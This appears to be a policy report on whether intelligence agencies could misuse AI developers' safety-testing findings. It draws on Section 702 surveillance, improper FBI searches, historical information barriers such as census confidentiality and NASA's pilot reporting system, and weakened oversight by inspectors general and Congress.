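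These are real purpose limits, but the purpose is broad, because foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign country that relates to American defence or foreign policy. The rules also protect mainly Americans, so they would do little to stop an agency from using a software flaw it found in a German researcher's email.

Section 702 also has an information barrier. The FBI receives messages only for targets relevant to one of its open, full national security investigations. Those targets made up about 3% of the total in 2025, or roughly 10,600 people and groups. Each agency can search only its own collection.

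The agencies may not target Americans, but when a target in Beirut emails someone in Chicago, they collect both sides of the conversation. From early on, the FBI could search this data for Americans' messages, including for evidence of ordinary crimes. In 2011 the government persuaded the secret court to loosen the rules so that the NSA and CIA could search for Americans too, and the public found out from another Snowden document two years later. The government had changed how the data was used without breaking any rule. A developer should therefore ask for a say in any amendment to a use restriction, as well as in the original wording.

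Lawyers disagree about whether searching stored messages needs its own justification. *Section 702*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the government needs no warrant to read information it already lawfully holds, and notes that the surveillance court has ruled this way four times. The paper compares these searches to the FBI getting a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority in a fraud case. But Congress restricts the use of tax returns in other criminal investigations, usually by requiring a judge's order, so the comparison also shows that the government can lawfully hold information without being allowed to use it for every purpose.

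A federal appeals court in New York held in 2019 that the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, treats searching collected data for an American's messages as a separate event from collecting them. A trial judge later ruled that the searches in that case were unconstitutional. A developer can't count on a similar constitutional argument for a bug report it shared voluntarily. If an agency claims to own what it lawfully received, the developer can rely only on the limits it wrote into the agreement.

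### The 278,000 improper searches

In May 2023 the government released a 2022 surveillance court opinion disclosing that the FBI had improperly searched foreign intelligence data, including Section 702 data, roughly 278,000 times in 2020 and early 2021. FBI staff had looked for messages of crime victims, people arrested at protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and suspects in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department lawyers found that only eight of those search terms were linked closely enough to foreign influence to justify a search.

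Part of the problem was a default setting. The FBI's system searched Section 702 data along with its other files unless the employee opted out, so someone could search it without meaning to. The FBI reversed the default in 2021 and began to require a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. The numbers then fell sharply, as figures from ODNI and Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* show:

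| Reporting year | FBI searches for Americans | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Every search |
| 2022 | 119,383 (about 200,000 by the old method) | Different search terms |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Different search terms |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Different search terms |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Different search terms |

The change in counting explains some, but not most, of the fall after 2021. ODNI calls the 2025 increase slight, though the figure rose by about a third. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center also search for Americans. Together they reported 7,724 terms used to search message contents in 2025, more than the FBI reported.

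In April 2024 Congress wrote many of the FBI's new practices into law in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. FBI staff must now train every year and opt in to each search of Section 702 data. To search for an American, they must also justify the search in writing and get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval. The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. The law also bans searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, except to meet legal disclosure duties or address a threat to someone's life or safety.

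Reported error rates are now low. The surveillance court put the FBI's error rate below 2% in 2023, and a government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives a compliance rate of 98.9%. If that rate applied to all 7,413 search terms from 2025, about 80 would have been noncompliant.

### Whether oversight worked

Defenders of the programme say oversight worked, because Justice Department auditors found the improper searches and reported them to the court, and the FBI changed its system. According to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025), the department's inspector general concluded that the FBI was apparently "no longer engaging in the widespread noncompliant querying" of a few years earlier. PCLOB, the privacy board, found that advance approval had helped reduce violations and that the FBI's audits had become more thorough. But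 the inspector general looked at only one year, and ArcaMax (2025) notes that his office couldn't say the problems were "entirely in the past".

Critics reply that the correction took years and that the problem kept coming back. The court had found the FBI's search rules inadequate in 2018, after the bureau, against its lawyers' advice, searched the data for information about more than 70,000 people with access to its buildings and systems. In 2016 the government told the court that NSA analysts had also broken the rules, by repeatedly searching one part of the Section 702 data for information about Americans, which had been banned since 2011. The court criticised the NSA's lack of candour, and in 2017 the agency ended the most intrusive type of collection involved.

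Another violation began to emerge four months after the 2024 reforms. Just Security reports that in August 2024 the Justice Department learned of an FBI filter that listed everyone in contact with a foreign target and let staff select one person's messages. The FBI hadn't classed this as searching, so it hadn't counted the searches, and staff had probably not obtained the required approvals. The department took months to decide whether the rules applied, and the FBI didn't turn off the filter until early 2025. Officials told the court they no longer had the records to check whether past uses were proper.

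The American Prospect (2026) cites a New York Times report that a judge renewed the programme on 17 March 2026 but objected to tools of this kind. The Brennan Center says the opinion reportedly covers the NSA and CIA as well as a second FBI tool. The government had not published the opinion by early December, so outsiders can't check either account or judge how serious the violations were.

The new default and approvals almost certainly prevented many improper searches, but the 98.9% compliance rate covers only the searches that the FBI recorded as searches. An AI testing agreement could fail in the same way if an agency classed offensive work as "evaluation". The agreement should therefore require staff to refer doubtful cases to someone outside the agency before going ahead.

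Section 702 also has safeguards that no published AI testing agreement has: database searches leave a record, the Justice Department audits those records, and a judge can refuse to renew the programme. Even so, large-scale misuse continued for years. Some FBI employees also told the inspector general that "audit fatigue" had made colleagues reluctant to search the data at all, which could mean missing a real threat.

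### The failed renewal of 2026

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date so that members would have to reconsider it regularly, and it was due to expire on 20 April 2026. A five-year renewal failed, as did an 18-month renewal that President Trump wanted, so Congress extended the law only to 30 April (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). The House then passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up (The Washington Times, 2026). The House passed a second extension by 261 votes to 111, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). That extension ran out on 12 June.

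The main dispute was whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for an American's messages. The government used to argue that warrants would overwhelm the courts. That was plausible when it ran 200,000 searches a year, but is much less plausible now that it runs 7,413. Just Security adds that most proposals would let the FBI first check whether the American had been in contact with a target, a step that would eliminate at least 62% of the warrant applications.

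*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) attributes a collapse in Democratic support to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist who had worked on mortgages, as temporary head of the intelligence office. Privacy rules that depend on officials' judgement are harder to defend when legislators distrust those officials.

Collection continues under the court's March approval. The Congressional Research Service explains that when the approval expires, the government would generally need a court order for each target, based on evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. ODNI counted only 606 targets under such individual orders in 2025, so most of the current surveillance would have to stop or move to another legal basis. Two Republican committee chairs have asked the administration to prepare an executive order in case it needs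 one.

In November the Attorney General and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. More than 25 civil society groups objected to adding the measure to the annual defence bill without a full debate. Representative Himes and Senator Warner want a renewal before the new Congress sits, while Senator Wyden opposes one without major reforms. Negotiators had not reached an agreement by 18 November. The expiry date has given critics bargaining power they would not have had under a permanent law. A testing agreement that lapses unless both sides renew it would give a developer the same kind of bargaining power.

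### What companies could tell the public

Before the leaks, Yahoo refused a directive under the temporary law that preceded Section 702, and the government sought fines of at least $250,000 a day. The law expired during the case, but the surveillance court ruled in 2008 that the directive was still binding. Yahoo lost on appeal and complied, and the public did not learn that it was the company involved until 2013. The ruling is one reason to expect similar challenges to fail today. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that advocates on all sides of the debate expected them to fail.

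After the PRISM story, Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn asked the surveillance court for permission to publish how many orders they received. They wanted to show customers that the orders affected a small share of accounts. The government feared that foreign spies would use exact figures to work out which services to avoid. The two sides settled in January 2014, which let the companies publish their figures in broad bands. Congress wrote a similar system into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. Companies can choose bands of 1,000, 500, 250 or 100, but those that choose 250 or 100 must combine every type of national security demand into one total.

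Readers learn little when a company reports receiving 0 to 499 orders. The true number could rise from one to 499 without changing the published figure, and if the next report gives 500 to 999, the increase could be a single order. Readers also can't tell from the number of orders how many people are affected, because one Section 702 directive can cover thousands of accounts.

Companies may publish a separate band for the number of accounts affected, which is more informative when that number is large. Suppose a company received one directive and handed over data on 40,200 accounts. It would report 0 to 499 orders and 40,000 to 40,499 accounts, and the second figure is accurate to about 1%. But neither figure would show what the agencies did with the data. Audits of the FBI's own records uncovered the 278,000 improper searches, which no company could have counted.

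Twitter sued in October 2014 for the right to publish more precise figures. A federal appeals court ruled against it in March 2023, holding that the restrictions were narrow enough to satisfy the First Amendment. The judges relied partly on classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers could not see. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024, more than nine years after Twitter sued. An AI developer would do much better to secure the right to publish before it signs a testing agreement.

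### Encryption

Companies also reduced what they could hand over. In October 2013 the Washington Post reported that the NSA and GCHQ were copying data from private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad. This copying was separate from PRISM and the surveillance court did not supervise it, so the limits on PRISM had not protected the companies' data on these links. Google and Yahoo then encrypted them. By early 2017 about half of the web pages loaded in Firefox were encrypted, and WhatsApp had given more than a billion users end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message.

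End-to-end encryption protects messages even if an agency ignores its purpose limits, because the company has no readable copy to hand over. When a grand jury demanded records from the messaging service Signal in October 2026, Signal supplied only the dates an account was created and last connected. Most companies keep more, including records of who contacted whom. One drawback of encryption is that a user who loses the key may lose the data.

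Encryption can protect a safety finding on its way to a maintainer or in a researcher's files, but not from testing staff who are meant to read it. The closest equivalent to encryption in that case is withholding the attack method from those staff.

### A transparency report for AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests for their customers' data, much as Google does. No developer appears to publish a regular report on government access to its models and safety findings, but most parts of such a report exist in some form, as the table shows.

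| What a developer could publish | What readers would learn | Closest thing published so far |
|---|---|---|
| Each agency with access, and the dates | Whether an agency that hacks had the model before defenders did | Developers and testing institutes name some pre-release testers. |
| Which versions had reduced safeguards | How dangerous the shared model was | NIST says developers often supply such versions, without listing them. |
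| The number of findings shared, with and without attack methods | How much could help an operational unit | Anthropic counts flaws it has reported to maintainers. |
| Permitted uses, in the agreement's own words | Whether the limits exclude hacking | OpenAI quotes parts of its Defense Department contract. |
| Requests the developer refused or narrowed | Whether it can say no | Anthropic explained its refusal to accept "any lawful use". |
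| Suspected breaches and the agency's response | Whether anyone enforces the limits | None. |

The reporting bands for surveillance orders wouldn't apply to this report, because a developer that volunteers a model isn't obeying such an order. Classification or a secrecy term in the agreement could still prevent publication. Bands would also be useless at this scale, since a developer may deal with only five or six agencies. Publishing exact figures six months after each test would work better, as many of the flaws involved should be fixed by then.

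An agency could reasonably object to a report that revealed a particular operation or which foreign system the agency was studying. The developer could leave those details out and still say whether any operational unit had access. If it couldn't say even that, it could regularly publish a statement that no operational unit had access, and stop when this was no longer true. Some internet companies have used such statements, known as warrant canaries, to signal that they had received secret orders. American courts have not settled whether the government can force a company to keep publishing one that has become false, so the developer should get the agency's written consent to the arrangement at the start.

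## How information barriers held in other government work

Governments had to restrict information to its original purpose long before AI testing began. In five earlier cases, one group had information or access that others in government wanted for a different purpose. The cases involve census forms, weapons inspections, vaccination, aviation safety and counterterrorism.

### Census records in wartime

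Before the 1910 census, President Taft publicly promised that it had nothing to do with taxation, army service or law enforcement. In *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (2009), the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer recount that during the First World War officials used people's census answers to prosecute men who had not registered for the draft. The Wilson administration argued that a presidential proclamation did not have the force of law.

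In 1929 Congress passed a law that allowed the Census Bureau to use people's answers only for statistics and to show individual forms only to its own sworn employees. The law also banned any use of the information that would harm the person it described. It was both a purpose limit and an information barrier. Its first serious challenge came in late 1939, when the Justice Department and military intelligence drafted a bill to open the forms to the FBI and the armed forces. The bureau's director, William Lane Austin, opposed the bill, and the administration dropped it early in 1940.

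A year later the administration forced Austin to retire. Anderson and Seltzer found in *Discussion* that his successor, J.C. Capt, began working to change the law within days of his appointment. Capt's first bill stalled in the House, but after the attack on Pearl Harbor he had the change added to a larger bill. In March 1942 the Second War Powers Act let the commerce secretary give census data to any federal agency for use in the war. The act covered data the department already held, including answers people had given in 1940 under the old promise.

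Agencies used the new law to make at least 31 requests for business data in the first 96 days after the president issued rules for it. On 4 August 1943 the treasury secretary, whose department included the Secret Service, asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The bureau supplied them within seven days, according to Scientific American's *Confirmed*. The official reason was a threat that a Japanese American man had allegedly made against President Roosevelt 17 months earlier, but the man had been in hospital with schizophrenia since then. Seltzer thought the quick reply suggested a routine procedure. The surviving records don't show the bureau giving out Japanese Americans' names for any other area.

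The bureau had also given the army counts of Japanese Americans for areas as small as a city block. The counts included no names, but they helped the army force Japanese Americans from their homes on the West Coast. The 1929 law protected individual forms but not totals. A summary of a safety finding can be misused in a similar way, even if it leaves out the attack method.

For decades the bureau denied releasing names, and it had no record of doing so. Anderson and Seltzer found copies of the memos in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk and published their discovery in 2007, 64 years after the release. Kenneth Prewitt, a former director of the bureau who had apologised in 2000 for its release of neighbourhood data, called the new evidence convincing.

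The wartime exception lapsed in 1947, and the 1929 rules applied again. Investigators kept looking for other ways to get census information. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could obtain a paper company's own copies of its census forms. Congress overturned the result the next year.

The Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for federal agencies, concluded in *Census Confidentiality and the PATRIOT Act* (2010) that the counterterrorism law passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 did not override the current law protecting census data, so the commerce secretary did not have to hand the data over. The FBI agreed, but the Justice Department's National Security Division argued that a court might be able to order disclosure under the counterterrorism law's power to demand "any tangible things".

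The public could read that opinion only after EFF, a digital rights group, won a four-year lawsuit. In 2018 a congressman asked whether the Justice Department still agreed with it. Talking Points Memo's *Newly Released DOJ Email Prompts Questions About Census Confidentiality* reports that John Gore's chief of staff advised Gore, who was responsible for the answer, not to say directly, in case the issue came up again. The opinion interprets the law but doesn't change it, so a later administration could adopt a different reading without going to Congress.

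Officials can also change the bureau's technical protections without a new law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which is also CAISI's parent, restricted the bureau's practice of making small random changes to published figures so that nobody can work out one person's answers. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) calls this noise infusion. Bureau officials said the restriction meant they would have to stop publishing some data sets, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). Withholding the data keeps people's answers private but deprives researchers and small communities of figures they use.

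### UN weapons inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it inspectors, technicians and equipment, which the commission said it used only for disarmament. The Security Council oversaw the commission, but neither had a good way to check what borrowed staff told their own governments.

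American intelligence agencies wanted to know about Saddam Hussein's security services, which guarded both him and the weapons programmes. In January 1999 the Clinton administration confirmed that, at UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the services' coded radio messages. Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the United States gave UNSCOM's leaders the information relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Newspapers reported that the intercepted information had helped the United States choose targets for air strikes the previous month. Officials blamed Iraq for using the same services to protect its weapons and its president.

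The second allegation was more serious. In March the Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in a system they installed in 1996 to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. The antennas picked up messages between Iraqi commanders. Springer writes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that this operation, unlike the first, reportedly took place without UNSCOM's knowledge and had nothing to do with banned weapons.

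The White House neither confirmed nor denied the report about the antennas. Its spokesman, David Leavy, acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but said everything it did was meant to support UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. He also denied that it had used intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to try to overthrow the Iraqi government. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, said they knew nothing of such an operation. In January, before the report on the antennas, the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, had said he had "only rumours" of UNSCOM helping American spies. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM* (1999) adds that neither he nor his staff could see classified American intelligence.

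In 2002 Ekéus went further and accused the United States and other powers of exploiting the inspections for their own ends, including to follow Saddam's movements, according to The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors*. His account supports the general charge, but the report of the hidden antennas still rests mainly on unnamed American officials, whereas the administration confirmed the radio interception.

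Iraq had already blocked the inspections in 1998 when the press reports appeared, but the reports made its complaints about spying more believable and greatly weakened UNSCOM's position. The UN replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose staff were UN employees rather than people on loan. Governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but could not expect any in return, much like the one-way barrier suggested earlier for the NSA. UNMOVIC worked in Iraq for less than four months before the 2003 invasion, too short a time to show whether the new rules would hold.

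### The CIA's vaccination ruse in Pakistan

While searching for Osama bin Laden, the CIA recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination programme in Abbottabad, hoping to get DNA from people living in bin Laden's compound. The agency had made no public promise to stay out of vaccination programmes, and Pakistani parents had only an unwritten expectation that health workers were there to protect their children. The press revealed the ruse in July 2011, about two months after American forces killed bin Laden.

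The Taliban used the story to campaign against vaccines. A loss of trust should have reduced vaccination most among children who were due for vaccines after the news broke, in the places most open to the Taliban's message. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) therefore compared children of different ages across districts. It found that vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts with strong electoral support for Islamist parties, relative to districts with less support.

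This is good evidence of harm, but it doesn't mean vaccination fell by that much across Pakistan. The estimate also combines the effects of the ruse and the propaganda, and assumes that vaccination would otherwise have followed similar trends in both groups of districts.

In January 2013 the deans of a dozen American public health schools asked President Obama to stop intelligence agencies from using vaccination programmes. His counterterrorism adviser, Lisa Monaco, replied in May 2014 that the CIA's director had ordered the agency in August 2013 to make no operational use of these programmes or their workers. The agency would also not seek or use genetic material obtained through them. The policy applied worldwide, to foreigners as well as Americans.

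The pledge is more specific than most purpose limits in published AI agreements, because it bans a particular kind of operation and covers the material the operation would produce. But it is one agency's policy rather than a law, and a later director could withdraw it in secret. It doesn't bind military intelligence or mention other kinds of medical work. Nobody has publicly reported a breach since, though outsiders can't check whether one has occurred.

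### Pilots' reports to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew and air traffic control had misunderstood each other. NASA (2021) explains that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew told United, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

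The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots and can suspend their licences, set up its own safety reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The main airline pilots' union said pilots would not report if the FAA received the reports, and suggested NASA, which studied human error in flight but could not punish anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA runs it, and the FAA still funds it.

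A pilot sends NASA a report with their name and contact details on a detachable strip. Two analysts read the report within five working days and may call the pilot to ask questions. If they see an urgent danger, they warn whoever can fix it without saying who reported it. NASA then returns the strip to the pilot as proof that they reported, removes other identifying details and destroys the original. The anonymous version may go into a public database.

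Federal regulations bar the FAA from using the reports to punish pilots, except when they concern accidents or crimes. Pilots also get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions apply:

- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
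- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the system had received 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023. It averaged about 400 a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. It had issued 7,436 safety alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a marking that pilots could miss in bad weather.

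NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. Pilots can check this fairly well, because the FAA can't secretly suspend a licence, so a pilot punished over a report would know and could complain. The number of reports is weaker evidence of trust, since many pilots probably file mainly to get immunity, but few would file if they thought the FAA could read their names.

A similar body could receive reports of dangerous AI behaviour, but removing the reporter's name wouldn't be enough, because the report would still contain the attack method. The body could send the method only to the maintainers and then destroy its own copy, as NASA destroys the original reports.

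### The FBI's wall before 2001

A 1978 law let the FBI wiretap suspected spies and terrorists with the surveillance court's approval, without the evidence of a crime that an ordinary wiretap requires. Prosecutors could have used these wiretaps to get around that requirement, so judges asked whether gathering intelligence was the main purpose of the surveillance. In 1995 the Justice Department set rules on what intelligence investigators could tell prosecutors, creating a separation that people called "the wall".

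The surveillance court enforced the barrier between intelligence and criminal investigators. In September 2000 the government admitted errors in about 75 wiretap applications, and many of the errors involved improper sharing of information with criminal investigators. The court barred one FBI supervisor from appearing before it, and other agents became more cautious.

In August 2001 the FBI learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, an al-Qaeda suspect, was in the United States. A New York agent investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of an American warship wanted to join the search. FBI headquarters told him he couldn't, because he was a criminal investigator. He replied in an email that "someday someone will die". Less than two weeks later, al-Mihdhar helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

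The email became public in September 2002, when the agent testified to a congressional inquiry into the attacks. In 2004 the independent commission on the attacks found that the officials involved had misunderstood the rules, which allowed the New York agent to join the search. The commission could not say that he would have found al-Mihdhar in time. The wall also doesn't explain the CIA's earlier failure to promptly tell the FBI what it knew about al-Mihdhar's travel.

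In October 2001 Congress changed the law so that intelligence needed to be only a "significant purpose" of the surveillance. The same legislation required criminal investigators to share foreign intelligence promptly with intelligence officials. The surveillance court tried to keep part of the wall, but in November 2002 a higher court overruled it and held that the 1978 law had never required such a strict separation. The FBI had been following stricter rules than the law required, and some of its agents believed the rules were even stricter than they were. Relaxing the barrier also carried risks, as the FBI's later searches of Section 702 data showed.

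An information barrier for AI findings could fail in the same way. If a tester at CAISI sees a model use a flaw that criminals are already exploiting in hospitals, but doesn't immediately know whom they may warn, they may tell nobody for fear of breaking a rule. The rules should name an official who can approve an urgent warning within hours, and they should be short enough for staff to remember.

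### What went with success

| Case | What officials promised | What enforced it | Who wanted the information | What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Statistical use only | A statute, until Congress set it aside | The FBI, military intelligence, the Secret Service and war agencies | The bureau gave out names and business data | Researchers found memos decades later |
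| UNSCOM | Disarmament use only | Security Council oversight | US intelligence agencies | The US kept some intercepts and reportedly hid antennas | Leaks to the press and partial official confirmation |
| Vaccination in Pakistan | Nothing until the pledge made public in 2014 | CIA policy since 2013 | The CIA | Vaccination fell in some districts | The press, in 2011 |
| ASRS | No use against pilots, with some exceptions | A regulation, and NASA's removal of names | The FAA | More than two million reports and no known breach of identity | NASA's published figures |
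| FBI wall | Limits on sharing with criminal investigators | The Justice Department and a secret court | Criminal investigators and prosecutors | Some improper sharing, then excessive caution | Court records and official inquiries |

ASRS is the only one of the five that seems to have protected its information while staying useful. NASA holds the reports and has no reason to punish pilots. The Census Bureau was also separate from the agencies that wanted its data, and its director, Austin, used that separation to resist them, but the administration could replace him with someone more willing. An independent body for AI findings would therefore need a director whom the president can't easily remove. It would also need its own staff, since UNSCOM's dependence on borrowed technicians gave American intelligence a way to infiltrate it.

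Destroying sensitive details early protected pilots from later policy changes. The Census Bureau kept its forms, so the 1942 law could apply to answers people gave two years earlier. A testing body that has deleted an exploit can't give it to an agency. Early deletion makes audits harder, but the body could keep a hash of the deleted file and a record of who had read it.

The FAA also needs pilots' reports. If it punished pilots who reported their mistakes, they would probably stop sending reports, just as they had failed to send them in 1975. By contrast, the Secret Service did not need people to answer the next census, and Pakistani children suffered much of the harm from the CIA's ruse. The NSA's position is closer to the FAA's as long as it relies on developers for early access to models.

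These conditions may not explain all of the difference, because the temptation was also much smaller. The FAA gives up only some fines and suspensions. The agencies in the census and Iraq cases wanted information about people they considered enemies, sometimes in wartime, and a working exploit for a common operating system is much more like that information than like the FAA's penalties. None of the five cases includes an independent body that protected something equally valuable to an intelligence agency for decades.

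These five cases can't show how often barriers fail, because they were chosen for being well documented. Barriers that work attract little attention, and a secret breach may never become public. The 1943 handover of names could easily have stayed hidden if the chief clerk's office had thrown away its copies. Adding other cases could also change the comparison. For example, Law360's *IRS-ICE Data Sharing Deal Lacked Safeguards, TIGTA Says* reports that a Treasury watchdog found inadequate protection for taxpayers' data in an agreement between the tax agency and immigration enforcement.

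## Inspectors general, Congress and public reporting

Suppose an agreement bars the NSA from using a developer's bug report in operations, and an analyst uses it anyway to break into a foreign ministry. The ministry may never discover the intrusion, and the developer almost certainly won't. Overseers who can read the agency's records are the most likely to catch the violation, and the United States has five main kinds of these overseers.

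| Overseer | Access | Independence | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency inspectors general, including those for Commerce, Defense and the NSA | Their own agency's records and staff | The president can dismiss them after giving Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons | Audit, investigate, refer crimes to prosecutors, report to Congress | They can't order an agency to stop; the defense secretary can block some intelligence inquiries |
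| Intelligence community's inspector general | Programmes under the Director of National Intelligence | The same rule on dismissal; the director can block an inquiry but must tell Congress | Audit, investigate, pass urgent complaints to Congress | No authority over CAISI |
| House and Senate intelligence committees | The president must keep them "fully and currently informed" | Elected, and in a separate branch of government | Subpoenas, hearings, budgets, new laws | They rely on agencies to tell them things, and can rarely repeat them |
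| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Most federal records | Its head serves 15 years, and only Congress can remove them | Audit and publish | It can't sue for foreign intelligence records |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified records on counterterrorism | Up to five members from both parties | Review, advise, publish | It covers only counterterrorism and can't enforce its advice |

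No single inspector general or congressional committee can easily trace a finding from CAISI to its use by a security agency. The Commerce Department's inspector general can check what CAISI received and whom it told, but not what the NSA did next. The Defense Department's inspector general covers both the NSA and Cyber Command, but not CAISI. Oversight in Congress is similarly split. The science and commerce committees oversee NIST, the intelligence committees oversee the NSA's spying, and the armed services committees receive notice of sensitive military hacking operations.

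The GAO could work across departments, but it has done little at the NSA. David Walker, then head of the GAO, told senators in 2008 that his agency still had office space at the NSA but didn't use it, because Congress wasn't requesting audits. The privacy board would be little help even at full strength, because its remit is counterterrorism, which doesn't cover hacking a trade ministry.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, has a more relevant job, which includes inspecting GCHQ's surveillance and reviewing how it decides whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret. The commissioner's staff could therefore notice if GCHQ kept secret a flaw that a developer had reported, although British law might well allow it.

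### The dismissals of 2025

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Defense Department, who had previously been the NSA's inspector general. Trump gave Congress neither the notice nor the detailed reasons the law requires. That September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, because Trump could give 30 days' notice and dismiss them again. The Senate has since confirmed his nominees for several of the posts.

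The offices still exist and still have working auditors. But if an inspector general finds that the NSA has misused a developer's exploit, reporting it could now end their career. Under the notice rule, Congress has at most a month to ask questions, and it didn't get that month in 2025.

In January 2025 Trump also removed the privacy board's three Democratic members, which left one member on a board that needs three for a quorum. Staff could finish work already under way, but the board couldn't adopt official findings. In May 2025 a trial judge ordered two of them reinstated, but an appeals court suspended the order. The board still appears to lack a quorum.

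The intelligence community's inspector general also handles complaints that staff want to send to Congress. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an urgent complaint is credible, and the Director of National Intelligence then has seven days to forward it. In 2019 the acting director held back a complaint about Trump's call with Ukraine's president, even though the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, had found it credible. Atkinson told the committees that the complaint existed, and they obtained it within weeks. Trump dismissed him the following April. A later complaint, about Tulsi Gabbard when she was director, took about eight months to reach congressional leaders, arriving in February 2026. A software repair typically takes six weeks, so a complaint about the misuse of a flaw could easily reach Congress after the flaw had been fixed.

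### Misleading testimony in 2013

At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper replied, and then added, "not wittingly." But the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, already knew about the programme. He had sent Clapper the question a day in advance, and afterwards his staff offered Clapper a chance to correct his answer.

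Wyden couldn't contradict Clapper in public without revealing classified information, so the false answer stood until the first Snowden story in June. Clapper then apologised to the committee, saying he had misunderstood the question. He kept his job until 2017, and prosecutors never charged him.

The committee's access had informed Wyden, at least, but he had no practical way to use what he knew. Congress ended the bulk collection of call records in 2015, after the leak had made it a public issue. If the NSA told the intelligence committees that it was using developers' findings in operations, members who objected would be in Wyden's position, able to cut a budget in a secret annex but not to warn the developer.

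### The CIA's search of Senate investigators' computers

The second case involved an information barrier between the CIA and the Senate Intelligence Committee. The committee was investigating the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects, and the agency required the committee's staff to read the files in a CIA building, on a CIA network. The two sides agreed to reserve part of the network for the committee's staff. In January 2014 CIA employees searched that part because they suspected that the staff had obtained an internal CIA review that the agency hadn't meant to give them.

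In a speech in March, Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, accused the CIA of the search. The CIA's director, John Brennan, denied that the agency had hacked into the Senate's computers. In July the CIA's inspector general, David Buckley, confirmed that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's area or caused others to do so. Three of them, who worked in information technology, had not been candid with his investigators. Brennan apologised to Feinstein.

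Buckley could establish this because he could question the employees and examine the network, which the committee controlled only nominally. But the Justice Department declined to open a criminal case. A review board that Brennan appointed recommended no discipline, partly because the CIA and the committee had never clearly agreed on the rules for the network. An employee who passes a developer's report to a hacking unit could offer the same defence if the agreement was a vague memorandum.

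### The halt to CAISI's publications

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of leading models. The newspaper relied on several people familiar with the matter (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The instruction isn't public.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter on 26 June. He argued that outside researchers build on CAISI's findings. He also said that CAISI had helped American businesses avoid security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek by publishing them. He asked for publication only "to the extent possible", which left the administration plenty of room to refuse.

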